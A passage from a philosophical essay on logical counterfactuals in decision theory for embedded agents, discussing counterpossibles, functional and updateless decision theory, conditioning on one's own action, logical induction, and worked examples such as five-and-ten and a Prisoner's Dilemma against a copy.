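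An example from David Vander Laan, reported in Kocurek's survey, shows why even the rule about possible suppositions is open to dispute. A student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim that Peano arithmetic would be consistent if the program printed "Contradiction!" seems false. But the computer could malfunction, so the antecedent is possible. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it is consistent in every possible world, so the rule makes the counterfactual true. When we judge it false, we seem to assume that the computer works properly, even though the program could then print "Contradiction!" only in an impossible world. An agent does much the same when it asks what would follow if its algorithm returned 5, since it isn't asking about a hardware fault.

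### Recent contributions to the dispute

Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, challenges Williamson's explanation of our mistakes about counterfactuals with impossible antecedents. Williamson holds that we judge a counterfactual by supposing its antecedent and asking whether its consequent then holds. He assumes that we reject inconsistent pairs of claims under any supposition. Torza argues that this assumption would also lead us to misjudge what is necessary, which Williamson defines as what would hold whatever were the case. We accept that if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, it would not be Phosphorus. We would then have to reject the claim that it would still be Phosphorus in that case, and so deny that the identity is necessary. The same reasoning would lead us to deny the necessity of every necessary truth.

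Torza suggests that we reject inconsistent pairs only under consistent suppositions. When we suppose that a figure is a round square, for example, we accept both that it is round and that it is square. With this change, our method of judging counterfactuals need not go wrong about counterpossibles, even if they are all true. But the change doesn't help an agent compare actions. If the agent supposes the impossible "A() = 5" and accepts that U() would return 5, it no longer has to reject the claim that U() would return 0.

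Dickson (2022) rejects vacuism in *Against Vacuism*. He argues that ordinary counterfactual reasoning drops background assumptions to make room for the antecedent, and that vacuism results from failing to do this when the antecedent is impossible. This fits const Low well, because the proof search there goes wrong by keeping the program's code as a premise while supposing that the program returns something other than what the code specifies. *Classical counterpossibles* examines how far a theory can reject vacuism while keeping classical logic. Of the four theories it presents, two allow no trivially true counterfactuals, and two allow them only when the antecedent is inconceivable as well as impossible.

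The philosopher Barbara Vetter argues that counterpossibles can be false only when we read them as claims about evidence. Kocurek's survey illustrates this reading with a detective who had narrowed the suspects to Jones and Smith, then learned that Smith was abroad at the time of the crime. "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith" is true as a description of where her evidence pointed, but false as a claim about what would have happened, because Smith would still have been abroad. If Vetter is right, conditional credence might capture everything non-trivial in "if A() had returned 5", and an account of logical uncertainty might be enough.

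### How functional decision theory uses these suppositions

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2018, requires more than evidence. An agent that follows it ranks options by what would happen if its decision algorithm recommended them. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), compares its rule with those of EDT and CDT. Let V(a, s) be the value of option a in state s, and let P(s || X) be the probability that s would hold if X did. The value of an option a is then the sum, over all states s, of

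- P(s given a) × V(a, s) in EDT;
- P(s || a) × V(a, s) in CDT;
- P(s || the algorithm recommends a) × V(a, s) in FDT.

In Newcomb's problem, FDT recommends taking only the closed box, because if the agent's algorithm recommended this, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and put the million in that box. EDT gives the same advice, but the two theories disagree in Smoking Lesion. In this case, a lesion that some people are born with causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so EDT advises against it. FDT recommends smoking to someone who enjoys it, because whether they have the lesion doesn't depend on what their algorithm recommends.

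FDT seems to need counterpossibles because what a given algorithm recommends in a given situation is a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves regard the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Kocurek replies that "my decision algorithm" can either name a particular function, whose outputs could not have been different, or describe whichever algorithm I happen to use. On the second reading, "if my decision algorithm had recommended one box" supposes something possible, because I could have used another algorithm. Kocurek argues that FDT still gives its intended advice on this reading.

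The reading suits most people, who don't know what algorithm they follow. Kocurek says that, given some modest further assumptions, the two readings are equivalent only for an agent that meets a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Such an agent is certain that it would still use its actual algorithm even if that algorithm recommended something else. A person might become this certain after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. Kocurek thinks the condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code.

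His argument therefore helps least with the agents that motivated the problem. A() has its own code and can reason about that exact program. Knowing one's code is not quite the same as Counterfactual Robustness, though, since an agent could know its code and still hold that its code would have been different if it had chosen differently. If it instead keeps the code fixed, it has to suppose that the same code makes a different choice, which is impossible.

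Kocurek argues that an agent can reason coherently from a logically impossible supposition. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had objected that such suppositions break the laws of probability. If we suppose "A and not A", both A and "not A" seem to get probability 1, yet their probabilities must sum to 1. Kocurek answers that "not" may mean one thing in the agent's reasoning and another in the theorist's description of it. The agent can then treat A and its own "not A" as both certain, while the theorist's probabilities, defined with the classical "not", obey the usual laws.

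We still need a way to find out which counterpossibles are true. Kocurek suggests reinterpreting the words that express the supposition. His example is "if Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would also be planets", which is true if we imagine a looser definition of "planet" but not if we imagine a bigger Pluto. Similarly, an agent could look for interpretations on which "A() = 5" is true and check what U() returns on them. Kocurek concedes that there are vastly many interpretations and that context determines which are reasonable. Much of the original difficulty therefore remains for an agent, which must still decide, for example, whether reinterpreting "A()" also means reinterpreting the name of a copy of A() inside the predictor.

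### What changes and what stays fixed

Ordinary counterfactuals pose a similar problem, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in 1947. When we say "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", we assume that the match is dry and that there is oxygen in the room. We can't assume every other actual fact, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Keeping only the facts that would still hold if I had struck the match is circular, because it explains one counterfactual by means of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists now think context determines which facts to keep, though how it does so remains difficult to specify.

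For a program, we have to decide which other computations would change if its output changed. A rule that covered every computation would also cover U(), and so determine the agent's payoff. Soares and Fallenstein use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show what depends on such a rule. In this game, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

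Suppose the opponent copies A()'s choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. If the opponent's choice changes with A()'s output, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If we instead hold the opponent's probability of cooperating fixed at p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. A() should therefore cooperate if the opponent's choice changes with A()'s output and defect if it doesn't.

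This opponent's code refers to A(), so the connection is plain. The connection is harder to find in other cases that Soares and Fallenstein mention, such as copies of A() written in another programming language or deliberately obscured, and agents that act on an imperfect model of A(). They also ask which laws of logic a supposed output breaks and how that affects other logical facts, but they are not sure these questions have meaningful answers.

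An adequate account of logical counterfactuals must distinguish between programs that return the same output. Suppose A() returns Low after a long computation. A translated copy of A() also returns Low, and so does const Low, a program that always returns Low. If A() had returned High, the copy should have returned High too, but const Low should still have returned Low. The account must therefore rely on something other than the outputs, such as how each program arrives at its output.

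## The argument that uncertainty about one's own action is enough

An agent that is still deliberating may be able to tell a copy of itself from const Low by conditioning on its own action, without a theory of logical counterfactuals. Suppose it has not finished running A(), but has proved that a translated copy returns whatever A() returns, and has read the one line of const Low. Conditional on A() returning High, the copy returns High with probability 1, and const Low returns High with probability 0. A good account of logical counterfactuals should give the same answers.

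This suggests an argument that an embedded agent needs logical uncertainty but not logical counterfactuals. The argument has four premises:

1. Before an agent finishes deciding, it does not know what its program will return.
2. It therefore gives every option a positive probability.
3. Its expected utility conditional on each option is therefore defined.
4. These conditional expected utilities measure what each option would bring about.

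If the premises are true, the agent can rank its options by their conditional expected utilities and take the best one. It never has to consider what would happen if its program returned something other than what it actually returns. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, hold instead that a decision theory for intelligent embedded agents must include counterpossibles.

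The argument is attractive partly because it relies on probabilities for logical sentences, which a bounded agent needs anyway to make guesses about digits of pi or the behaviour of other programs. Logical induction shows that a computable process can supply these probabilities. The argument also explains why the original puzzle seemed so hard. Supposing that A() = 5 seems absurd to someone who knows that A() returns 10. The agent doesn't know this while it is deliberating, so for the agent the supposition is no stranger than supposing that some distant digit of pi is odd.

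The first three premises are about the agent's state of mind, and only the fourth connects that state to the world. An agent that can work out its own action early is a problem for premises 2 and 3, but premise 4 can fail even when the agent is thoroughly uncertain about what it will do.

### Updateless decision theory and counterfactual nonrealism

The best-known decision rule of this kind, now called updateless decision theory (UDT), comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai imagines an algorithm S that has access to its own source code and to an input X containing all its memories and observations, and that has to choose an output Y. If S returned Y on this input instead of some other output Z, any program that calls S would receive Y, and someone who knew that program could trace the difference through the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects computational consequences.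 The choice of Y would also have logical consequences for any program that calls S', an algorithm with different code that always returns the same output as S.

Dai treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. An agent that is not logically omniscient can't be sure how this program will run, so Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition subroutine". For each output Y, the subroutine supplies a probability distribution P_Y over the possible histories of the programs the agent cares about. If V(E) is the value of history E, the agent returns the Y with the highest

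sum, over all histories E, of P_Y(E) × V(E).

In the formula, P_Y(E) could mean the probability of E given that S returns Y, or the probability that E would occur if S returned Y. The second reading would make Dai's rule resemble functional decision theory, but Dai later explained P_Y as conditioning. To calculate an expected utility conditional on "I make this decision", an agent needs a formal meaning for that phrase, so Dai replaced it with a logical statement that certain source code returns a certain output. Conditioning on such a statement requires a probability distribution that represents uncertainty about logical facts. On this explanation, UDT relies on the four-premise argument.

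Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai's agent gives equal weight to both results, even after it has seen heads. Let q and r be the probabilities that Omega predicts payment if S returns "pay" and "refuse" on heads, respectively. Paying loses $100 on heads and gains an average of 10,000 × (q − r) dollars on tails, so the agent should pay if q exceeds r by more than 0.01. Omega's prediction is the output of a program that the agent may be unable to trace, so the agent has to get q and r from its mathematical intuition.

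Jessica Taylor describes a more philosophical version called counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it receives, and there is no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. The agent seems to have several possible futures because it is uncertain which action it will take. In Taylor's version, the agent compares actions using material conditionals, which it evaluates before it knows which of their antecedents is false. A variant uses conditional probabilities instead, and so avoids giving a high probability to silly conditionals about the five. A nonrealist who uses conditional probabilities would have to reword premise 4, because they don't think there is a fact about what an untaken action would have caused. They would say instead that an agent should choose by its conditional expected utilities.

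The drawback of nonrealism is that an agent can no longer compare its options once it knows which one it took. If it knows that it took the ten, every material conditional about taking the five is true, and conditional probabilities given the five are undefined. A more powerful agent that had worked out the choice in advance would never have had a comparison to make, so it is hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. A critic could try to reconstruct the probabilities the first agent had while deliberating, but const Low never had any, and it still seems true that const Low would have earned more by returning High.

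### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The argument gives an appealing result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier. Suppose the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, with the same code and the same inputs. The agent doesn't yet know which move its code returns, but it can prove that both programs return the same one. Conditional on cooperating, the agent is certain that the copy cooperates, so cooperating is worth 2; conditional on defecting, it is certain that the copy defects, so defecting is worth 1. Since cooperating is worth more, the agent and its copy both cooperate.

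The two programs could be running in different cities with no way to communicate. The agent doesn't need to believe that its move affects the copy's. It also doesn't need to imagine one program returning two different outputs, which was the mistake Soares and Fallenstein found in causal decision theory.

The calculation also works for an imperfect copy. Suppose that noise reverses the copy's move one time in ten, so that it matches the agent's move with probability 0.9. A mismatch pays the defector 3 and the cooperator 0, so

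- cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8;
- defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

In general, if the moves match with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so the agent should cooperate if m is above 0.75. If m is 0.5, the opponent's move is unrelated to the agent's, and defecting is better by 1. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself and much less over programs that only resemble it, but they ask how this would work, and conditional probability offers one answer.

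The agent's probability for its own move doesn't appear in these calculations, so the values against an exact copy are 2 and 1 whether it gives cooperating a probability of 0.5 or 0.01. The argument only requires this probability to be above zero.

### Predicting an act while deciding on it

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* The weak thesis is that agents don't assign these options probability 0 or 1. This supports the argument, because an option whose probability is neither 0 nor 1 has a positive probability. The strong thesis is that agents assign no probabilities to these options at all, which contradicts premise 2.

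In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends the strong thesis and also restates the weak one. His weak thesis is that the agent must treat every option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing it fully believes rules the option out. But a serious possibility can have probability zero. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads might not approach one half, even though the probability of that is zero. Levi's weak thesis therefore supports premise 1 but not the step from it to premise 2.

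The main arguments for the strong thesis treat an agent's probability as its betting rate, the highest price it would pay for a bet that returns a dollar. Rabinowicz reconstructs a 1977 argument by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that this fails for bets on one's own actions. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, but a bonus of more than 4 would change its mind. It should accept a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if it does A, because it can then do A and gain 5. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds, but the agent should refuse it because the gain is only 2. Its decision depends on the net gain, not the odds. Spohn concludes that the agent has no betting rate for A, and therefore no probability for it.

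Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's agent must be certain that it will do A once it has bet on doing A. It could be certain of this if it were certain of its own rationality. But an agent that is certain of its own rationality and can work out which option is best is also certain that it won't take a worse one, and even the weak thesis rules out that certainty.

Levi's own argument treats the bet and the choice as a single decision. In a five-and-ten version, the agent is offered a bet that pays $1 if it takes the ten. It can take either bill and accept or refuse the bet, which gives it four options. Accepting the bet and taking the ten is worth $11 minus the price of the bet, so no other option is better as long as the price is at most $1. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to $1 for the bet. If its betting rate is also its probability, it assigns probability 1 to taking the ten.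 Taking the five is then not a serious possibility, so taking the ten is the agent's only option.

Levi thinks this would make rational choice pointless, because a principle of choice should sometimes rule out an option that the agent really has. He claims that an agent can't use probabilities for its own options to calculate expected utilities, and calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. He does not claim that an agent would contradict itself by assigning them.

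Rabinowicz replies that an agent may be willing to take the ten and the bet together without being willing to take the bet on its own. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Levi answers that we can consider the bet on its own only when the agent is not choosing between the bills, and then the agent isn't deliberating, so prediction has nothing to interfere with.

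These arguments are weaker when the agent is a program. They depend on a close connection between probabilities and the bets an agent would accept, but a program can store a probability for "A() = 10" without being offered a bet. In a logical inductor, this probability is a price that depends on simulated traders, none of whom chooses which bill to take. Rabinowicz considers a similar division in people, whose minds might have one part that estimates probabilities and another that makes choices.

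Rabinowicz also points out that EDT ranks actions without using the probabilities of the actions themselves. An agent might have probabilities for consequences given actions but none for the actions, as long as the ones it has could be extended to a complete set. Premise 3 could then be true even if premise 2 were false. But the conditional probabilities would no longer come from the agent's uncertainty about its own output. A defender of the argument would have to explain where they do come from and what makes them correct, which is not obviously easier than giving an account of logical counterfactuals.

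Such gaps can also be hard to maintain. Suppose the agent believes that the imperfect copy will cooperate with probability 0.9 if the agent does, and with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. Suppose it also believes that it will itself cooperate with probability 0.9 if the copy does, and with probability 0.1 if the copy doesn't. The only unconditional probability of cooperating that fits all four numbers is 0.5. Rabinowicz notes that detailed evidence about how actions and outcomes are related can force an agent to have a probability for its own action.

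Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options. One of his objections, which Liu and Price discuss in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), is that an agent with no probabilities for its own options would also have none for some other events. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for his wife worrying. Similarly, an agent playing against an exact copy of itself would have no probability for the copy's move.

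Liu and Price don't find such gaps alarming, because they see deliberation as a kind of updating, which we should expect to leave temporary gaps. An airport arrivals board shows no time for a flight while the board's flaps are turning, and a detective working through new evidence may have no settled opinion until she finishes. Liu and Price defend a version of the strong thesis on this basis. If I am ordering breakfast and someone asks whether I expect to order toast, I can answer only by deciding whether to have it. My previous breakfasts might help an observer predict my order, but they don't settle the question for me. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, also thinks the thesis has something in its favour and objects that Hájek overlooks its most plausible version.

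Liu and Price concede that much of the dispute depends on what we mean by "agent" and "credence". A phone could predict my order while I was still making up my mind, and whether the prediction counts as mine depends on whether the phone counts as part of me. The philosopher Jim Joyce, whom they also discuss, treats half-formed intentions as beliefs about what one will do. He rejects Levi's thesis but agrees with him that it is always a mistake to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". The four-premise argument doesn't rely on this inference in the case of the copy, because its conclusion there doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to cooperate. An embedded agent can therefore have the probabilities that the argument requires, at least if one part of the agent can predict while another decides.

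Even so, premise 1 supports the argument less than it may seem to. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to expose a confusion about the consequences of actions, not to predict how machines will behave, so the problem would still matter even if realistic agents were always uncertain about their actions. They add that uncertainty may give every action a defined expected utility without making those expected utilities reasonable. Whether they are reasonable depends on premise 4.

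### Evidence about a fact and influence over it

An act can be evidence for something it does not cause. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) gives the example of learning that I own a Rolex and not a Timex. This should make me more confident that I am rich, because typically only rich people buy Rolexes, even though buying one makes me poorer. Conditioning on an act treats it as evidence in this way. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, so if an agent is certain that its options have no influence on a state of the world, that state has the same probability under every option.

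Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, makes a similar point about a man called Jack, who can get to town by taking a bus for £2 or hiring a chauffeured limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be absurd to advise him to hire it for that reason. When we evaluate an option, we consider what would follow from it and ignore what would have had to happen for the agent to choose it. Schwarz finds this practice puzzling, since we know that choices have causes. Conditioning on a choice, by contrast, takes account of whatever the choice is evidence for, whether that comes before or after the choice.

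The same difficulty can arise with a purely logical fact. Suppose an agent's program A() returns either X or Y. The agent gets 100 if a particular number is prime and nothing if it isn't, plus 1 if A() returns Y. The number is too large for the agent to test for primality before it has to act, and the agent gives it a probability of 0.5 of being prime. The agent knows from studying its code that an early part of its computation responds to features of the number, so it believes that A() will return X with probability 0.9 if the number is prime and 0.1 if it isn't.

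By the usual formula, the probability that the number is prime given that A() returns X is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The probability that it is prime given that A() returns Y is likewise 0.1. The conditional expected utilities are then

- 0.9 × 100 = 90 for X;
- 0.1 × 100 + 1 = 11 for Y.

Conditioning therefore favours X by a wide margin. But the agent can't make the number prime by returning X. If we hold the probability that the number is prime fixed at p, X is worth 100p and Y is worth 100p + 1, so Y is better by 1 whatever p is.

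The first three premises are true in this example. The agent doesn't know its output, it gives both options a probability of 0.5, and both conditional expected utilities are defined. If Y is the right choice, premise 4 must be false. The example is a logical version of Smoking Lesion, with primality in place of the lesion, and more logical uncertainty would not help. (Troll Bridge, a puzzle about an agent that reasons about its own proofs, challenges premise 4 in another way.)

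### Eells's defence of conditioning

Evidentialists have a reply to examples like this, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. He argued that a background cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows its beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the cause from its choice. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving. Someone who notices the craving should already think they probably have the lesion. Deciding to smoke gives them no further evidence of it, so EDT recommends smoking if they enjoy it. Philosophers often call this the tickle defence, because the agent feels a "tickle" of desire before acting on it.

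We can apply the defence to the prime number. Suppose the early part of the computation produces a leaning towards X or Y. The leaning is towards X with probability 0.9 if the number is prime and 0.1 if it isn't, and the number doesn't otherwise affect the output. If the agent detects a leaning towards X, the probability that the number is prime rises to 0.9 and stays there whichever option the agent considers, so X is worth 90 and Y is worth 91. If it detects a leaning towards Y, the probability falls to 0.1, so X is worth 10 and Y is worth 11. The agent should therefore return Y in both cases, as we wanted, and it needs only conditional probabilities to do so.

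The defence succeeds here because the agent can detect the leaning. An agent that has read its own code may still not know the intermediate results of running it, or which of them depend on the number. In the original version of the example, the agent knew only how the number and the output were correlated, so it could not separate them. Some of the correlation will also remain if the number also affects what the computation does after the agent last checks its leaning. Eells's reply therefore needs the additional premise that the agent knows about everything through which other facts influence its choice, which ordinary logical uncertainty doesn't guarantee.

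An evidentialist could also object that the example is unstable. Once the agent calculates that X is worth 90 and Y is worth 11, it will return X whether or not the number is prime. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore misrepresent its behaviour, and an agent that understood itself better would not have believed them. The objection is fair if the example is meant to describe a fully informed agent. But the four-premise argument concerns an agent that hasn't finished deliberating, and may well have beliefs it would give up after more thought. If the argument applies only to agents whose beliefs about themselves have already settled, then uncertainty is not enough.

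### Why the copy's move should change and the number should not

Many people who think the agent should cooperate with its copy also think it should return Y. It is hard to justify both answers by probabilities alone. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and the copy matches its choice 90% of the time. Then both cooperate with probability 0.45, both defect with probability 0.45, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.05. The other example has the same probabilities. The number is prime and A() returns X with probability 0.45, it is not prime and A() returns Y with probability 0.45, and each of the other two combinations has probability 0.05.

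The payoffs have the same structure too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent gets 2 if the copy cooperates, plus 1 if the agent defects. In the other problem, the agent gets 100 if the number is prime, plus 1 if the agent returns Y. If we reduced the prize for a prime number from 100 to 2, the two problems would be numerically identical, and conditioning would still favour X, by 1.8 to 1.2. A rule that uses only these probabilities and payoffs can't recommend cooperating in one problem and returning Y in the other.

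| How the agent evaluates its options | Against the copy | With the prime number |
|---|---|---|
| It conditions on its output. | Cooperate | Return X |
| It holds fixed whatever it can't causally affect. | Defect | Return Y |
| It lets the copy's move vary and holds primality fixed. | Cooperate | Return Y |

One reason to prefer the last row is that it agrees with what a programmer would do if they could replace A() before learning anything about the number. A program that always returns X will earn 50 on average, and one that always returns Y will earn 51. The old program did well when it returned X only because it tended to do so when the number was prime. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the programmer writes will also run in the copy, so a program that always cooperates earns 2 and one that always defects earns 1.

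Demski and Garrabrant explain why the agent can't use the programmer's method. When we imagine running different programs in the same problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else. They think most of the difficulty is in making this division. In these examples, we had to decide that the copy was part of the agent and the number wasn't. An agent that is part of the world can't observe where the division lies.

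Dai's notion of a logical consequence doesn't settle the matter either. Under this notion, a choice by S has consequences for any program that is sure to return the same output, which correctly includes the copy. But suppose A() returned X if and only if the number was prime. A program that tested the number and returned X for a prime would then always agree with A() in this problem, so by Dai's standard the result of that test would be a logical consequence of the agent's choice, just as the copy's move is.

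A better answer is that the number influences the computation at an early stage, whereas the copy carries out the whole computation, including its last step. Eells's defence can use this difference. Once the agent learns its leaning, its output is no longer evidence about the number, but it is still evidence about the copy, because the copy has the same leaning and responds to it in the same way. Cooperating with the 90% copy is therefore still worth 1.8, and defecting 1.2.

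The defence also distinguishes copies from programs that are merely similar. Suppose the opponent is a different program that tends to make the same move as the agent only because both respond to the same number. Once the agent knows its own leaning, its final move gives it no further evidence about the opponent. If it thinks the opponent will cooperate with probability 0.9, cooperating has an expected value of 1.8 and defecting 2.8, so it should defect. This seems right, since changing the agent's final step would not change the opponent's.

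An agent with enough self-knowledge could therefore get the intended answers in all these cases by conditioning. But this self-knowledge could undermine the earlier premises, because an agent that knows every step of its computation except the last may be able to work out the last step too. It would then give one of its options probability zero, and the expected utility conditional on that option would be undefined.

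## Conditioning on an action the agent can work out it will not take

Suppose A() returns 5 in the five-and-ten problem, which is a mistake. Conditioning on "A() = 10" should expose the mistake by showing the agent that the ten is worth more. Whether it does depends on how much the agent has already worked out about its own output.

Early in its deliberation, the agent might give "A() = 10" a probability of 0.2. As in the earlier calculation, the conditional probability that U() returns 10 is then 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. After more computation, both probabilities in this ratio might fall to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, but the ratio is still 1. Then the agent finishes a proof that A() returns 5. Both probabilities drop to zero, and the formula gives

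P(U() = 10 given A() = 10) = 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant derive this result for any payoff, so an agent that knows its own behaviour can't calculate an expected utility for an action it knows it won't take.

After the agent proves it will not take an action, we could keep using the last conditional probability it had before the proof. That gives the right answer here because the probability of the action and the joint probability of the action and the outcome fell in proportion. But a logically omniscient agent has no earlier value, and a bounded agent's value may have been changing right up to the proof. Soares and Fallenstein consider making the agent uncertain about how it will act, but they regard this as a partial and unsatisfactory remedy.

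### The price of a refuted action

In a logical inductor, the price of a refuted sentence converges to zero but can stay slightly above zero every day. As long as the price is above zero, prices conditional on that sentence are defined.

Cromwell's rule, which Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken", reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. It doesn't protect the agent, because "A() = 10" is a logical falsehood and so may be given a probability of 0. A stricter rule would forbid a probability of 0 until the agent had disproved the sentence, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors can break this rule. An untaken action may therefore have a probability of 0 on some days even before the agent works out that it won't take the action.

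Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of B given A so that it has a value even when the price of A is zero. It equals

- P(A and B) / P(A), if P(A and B) is less than P(A);
- 1, otherwise.

If P(A) is zero, P(A and B) can't be less than P(A), so the second line of the definition gives every B a conditional probability of 1. That line also handles prices that aren't yet consistent. In the paper's example, the market on day 17 prices "A and B" at 0.12 and A at 0.01, and dividing the first by the second would give a conditional probability of 1,200 percent.

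By this definition, an agent that had refuted "A() = 10" would be certain that taking the ten would bring $10, and equally certain that it would bring nothing and that it would bring a million. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 as the average of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to (k − 1)/k, where k sets the precision. If we rescale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, all these probabilities are 1 given the refuted action, so its expected utility is 1, the best possible value. But its expected loss, meaning 1 minus the utility, is also 1, the worst possible value.

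Garrabrant and colleagues call the definition nonstandard. They adopt it to simplify their theorems, not as advice about actions, and they invite readers to ignore the zero-price case or justify it by the principle of explosion. An agent comparing its options can't ignore that case, because it arises for exactly the options the agent rejects.

The theorem in "Logical Induction" that conditioning a logical inductor gives another logical inductor doesn't help either. Suppose we add "A() = 10" to a theory that refutes it. Once the refutation appears, no assignment of truth values agrees with everything the deductive process has produced. The logical induction criterion counts a trader's gains only in such assignments, so no trader can make unlimited gains after that day. Any prices then meet the criterion, including prices on which the ten is worthless.

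### A small probability in the wrong worlds

A proof that A() returns 5 is about code, and the machine running it might malfunction. The physical event "I take the ten" can therefore have a small positive probability even when the sentence "A() = 10" has probability zero. An agent that conditions on the physical event avoids dividing by zero, but if it is sure what its code returns, it is working out what the world is like when its hardware has failed.

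Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a suboptimal action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. When the agent conditions on taking the best action, it infers that it has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so it may rank the suboptimal action first. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar case in which you are confident that you almost always take the left path. A cosmic ray could damage your circuits and make you go right, but you would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. They add that if you always go left because of this reasoning, you have gone wrong.

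To put numbers on these cases, suppose that nine tenths of the remaining probability of taking the ten lies in fault worlds, where the damage leads to an outcome worth −100. The other tenth lies in normal worlds, where the ten is worth 10. The conditional value of taking the ten is

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89.

The agent therefore prefers the five. The total remaining probability doesn't affect this, because conditioning divides by it. If the total is one in a million, the fault worlds have nine tenths of a millionth, and dividing by the total gives 0.9. The share is the same if the total is one in a billion, so the ten is still worth −89. If a share s of the remaining probability lies in fault worlds, the ten is worth 10 − 110s, which is more than 5 only when s is below 1/22, or about 4.5%.

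This share changes as the agent thinks. By studying its code, the agent can rule out normal worlds in which the code returns 10, but it can't rule out a fault. Suppose the probability of taking the ten through a fault stays at 0.9 in a million while the agent becomes more certain about its code:

| Probability of taking the ten in a normal world | Share of fault worlds | Conditional value of the ten |
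|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | less than 0.001% | 10.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.09% | 9.9 |
| 0.00001 | 8% | 0.9 |
| 0.000001 | 47% | −42 |
| 0.0000001 | 90% | −89 |
| 0 | 100% | −100 |

Every row correctly gives what the agent should expect if it learns that it has taken the ten, but the lower rows are a poor guide to whether it should take the ten. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the real problem is that conditioning picks up correlations with whatever might cause the action, rather than that some probabilities are undefined. Those correlations should not affect a judgement about what the action would bring about.

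Based on Eells's defence, the agent could test its hardware first. If the test finds no damage, the agent can rule out most faults, and taking the ten regains much of its expected value. But a fault might occur between the test and the action, or damage the test. However rare such faults are, they will account for most of the remaining probability that the agent takes the ten once it has ruled out nearly all the normal worlds in which it does so.

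### Bets that never settle

We might expect experience to correct the agent's low estimate of the payoff from taking the ten. The usual test of a conditional probability is a called-off bet, which returns the stakes if the condition turns out false. A trader in the market that Garrabrant and colleagues describe can build such a bet from ordinary shares.

Suppose the market prices "A() = 10" at 0.01 and "A() = 10 and U() = 10" at 0.001, so that the conditional probability of getting $10 is only 0.1. A trader who thinks this is too low buys one share in the second sentence and sells a tenth of a share in the first. The two trades cancel out in cost. The trader then

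- gains 90 cents if the agent takes the ten and gets $10;
- loses 10 cents if the agent takes the ten and gets anything else;
- gains and loses nothing if the agent takes the five.

The agent takes the five, so the trader earns nothing from being right, and the market loses nothing by being wrong.

A trader who can prove that U() returns whatever A() returns has a better strategy. The two sentences are then equivalent, so the trader can buy a share in the cheaper one, sell a share in the more expensive one, and keep the difference of 0.9 cents without risk. Such trades put some pressure on the market to correct the error. But the profit on each pair can't exceed the price of "A() = 10", so it approaches zero as the agent becomes sure of taking the five. Prices of 0.001 and 0.0001 differ by less than a tenth of a cent but still give a conditional probability of 0.1. And when the payoff depends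 on the physical world rather than on a proof, the trader can only use the called-off bet.

Repeating the problem doesn't help if the agent takes the five every time, because it never observes the $5 it forgoes in each round.

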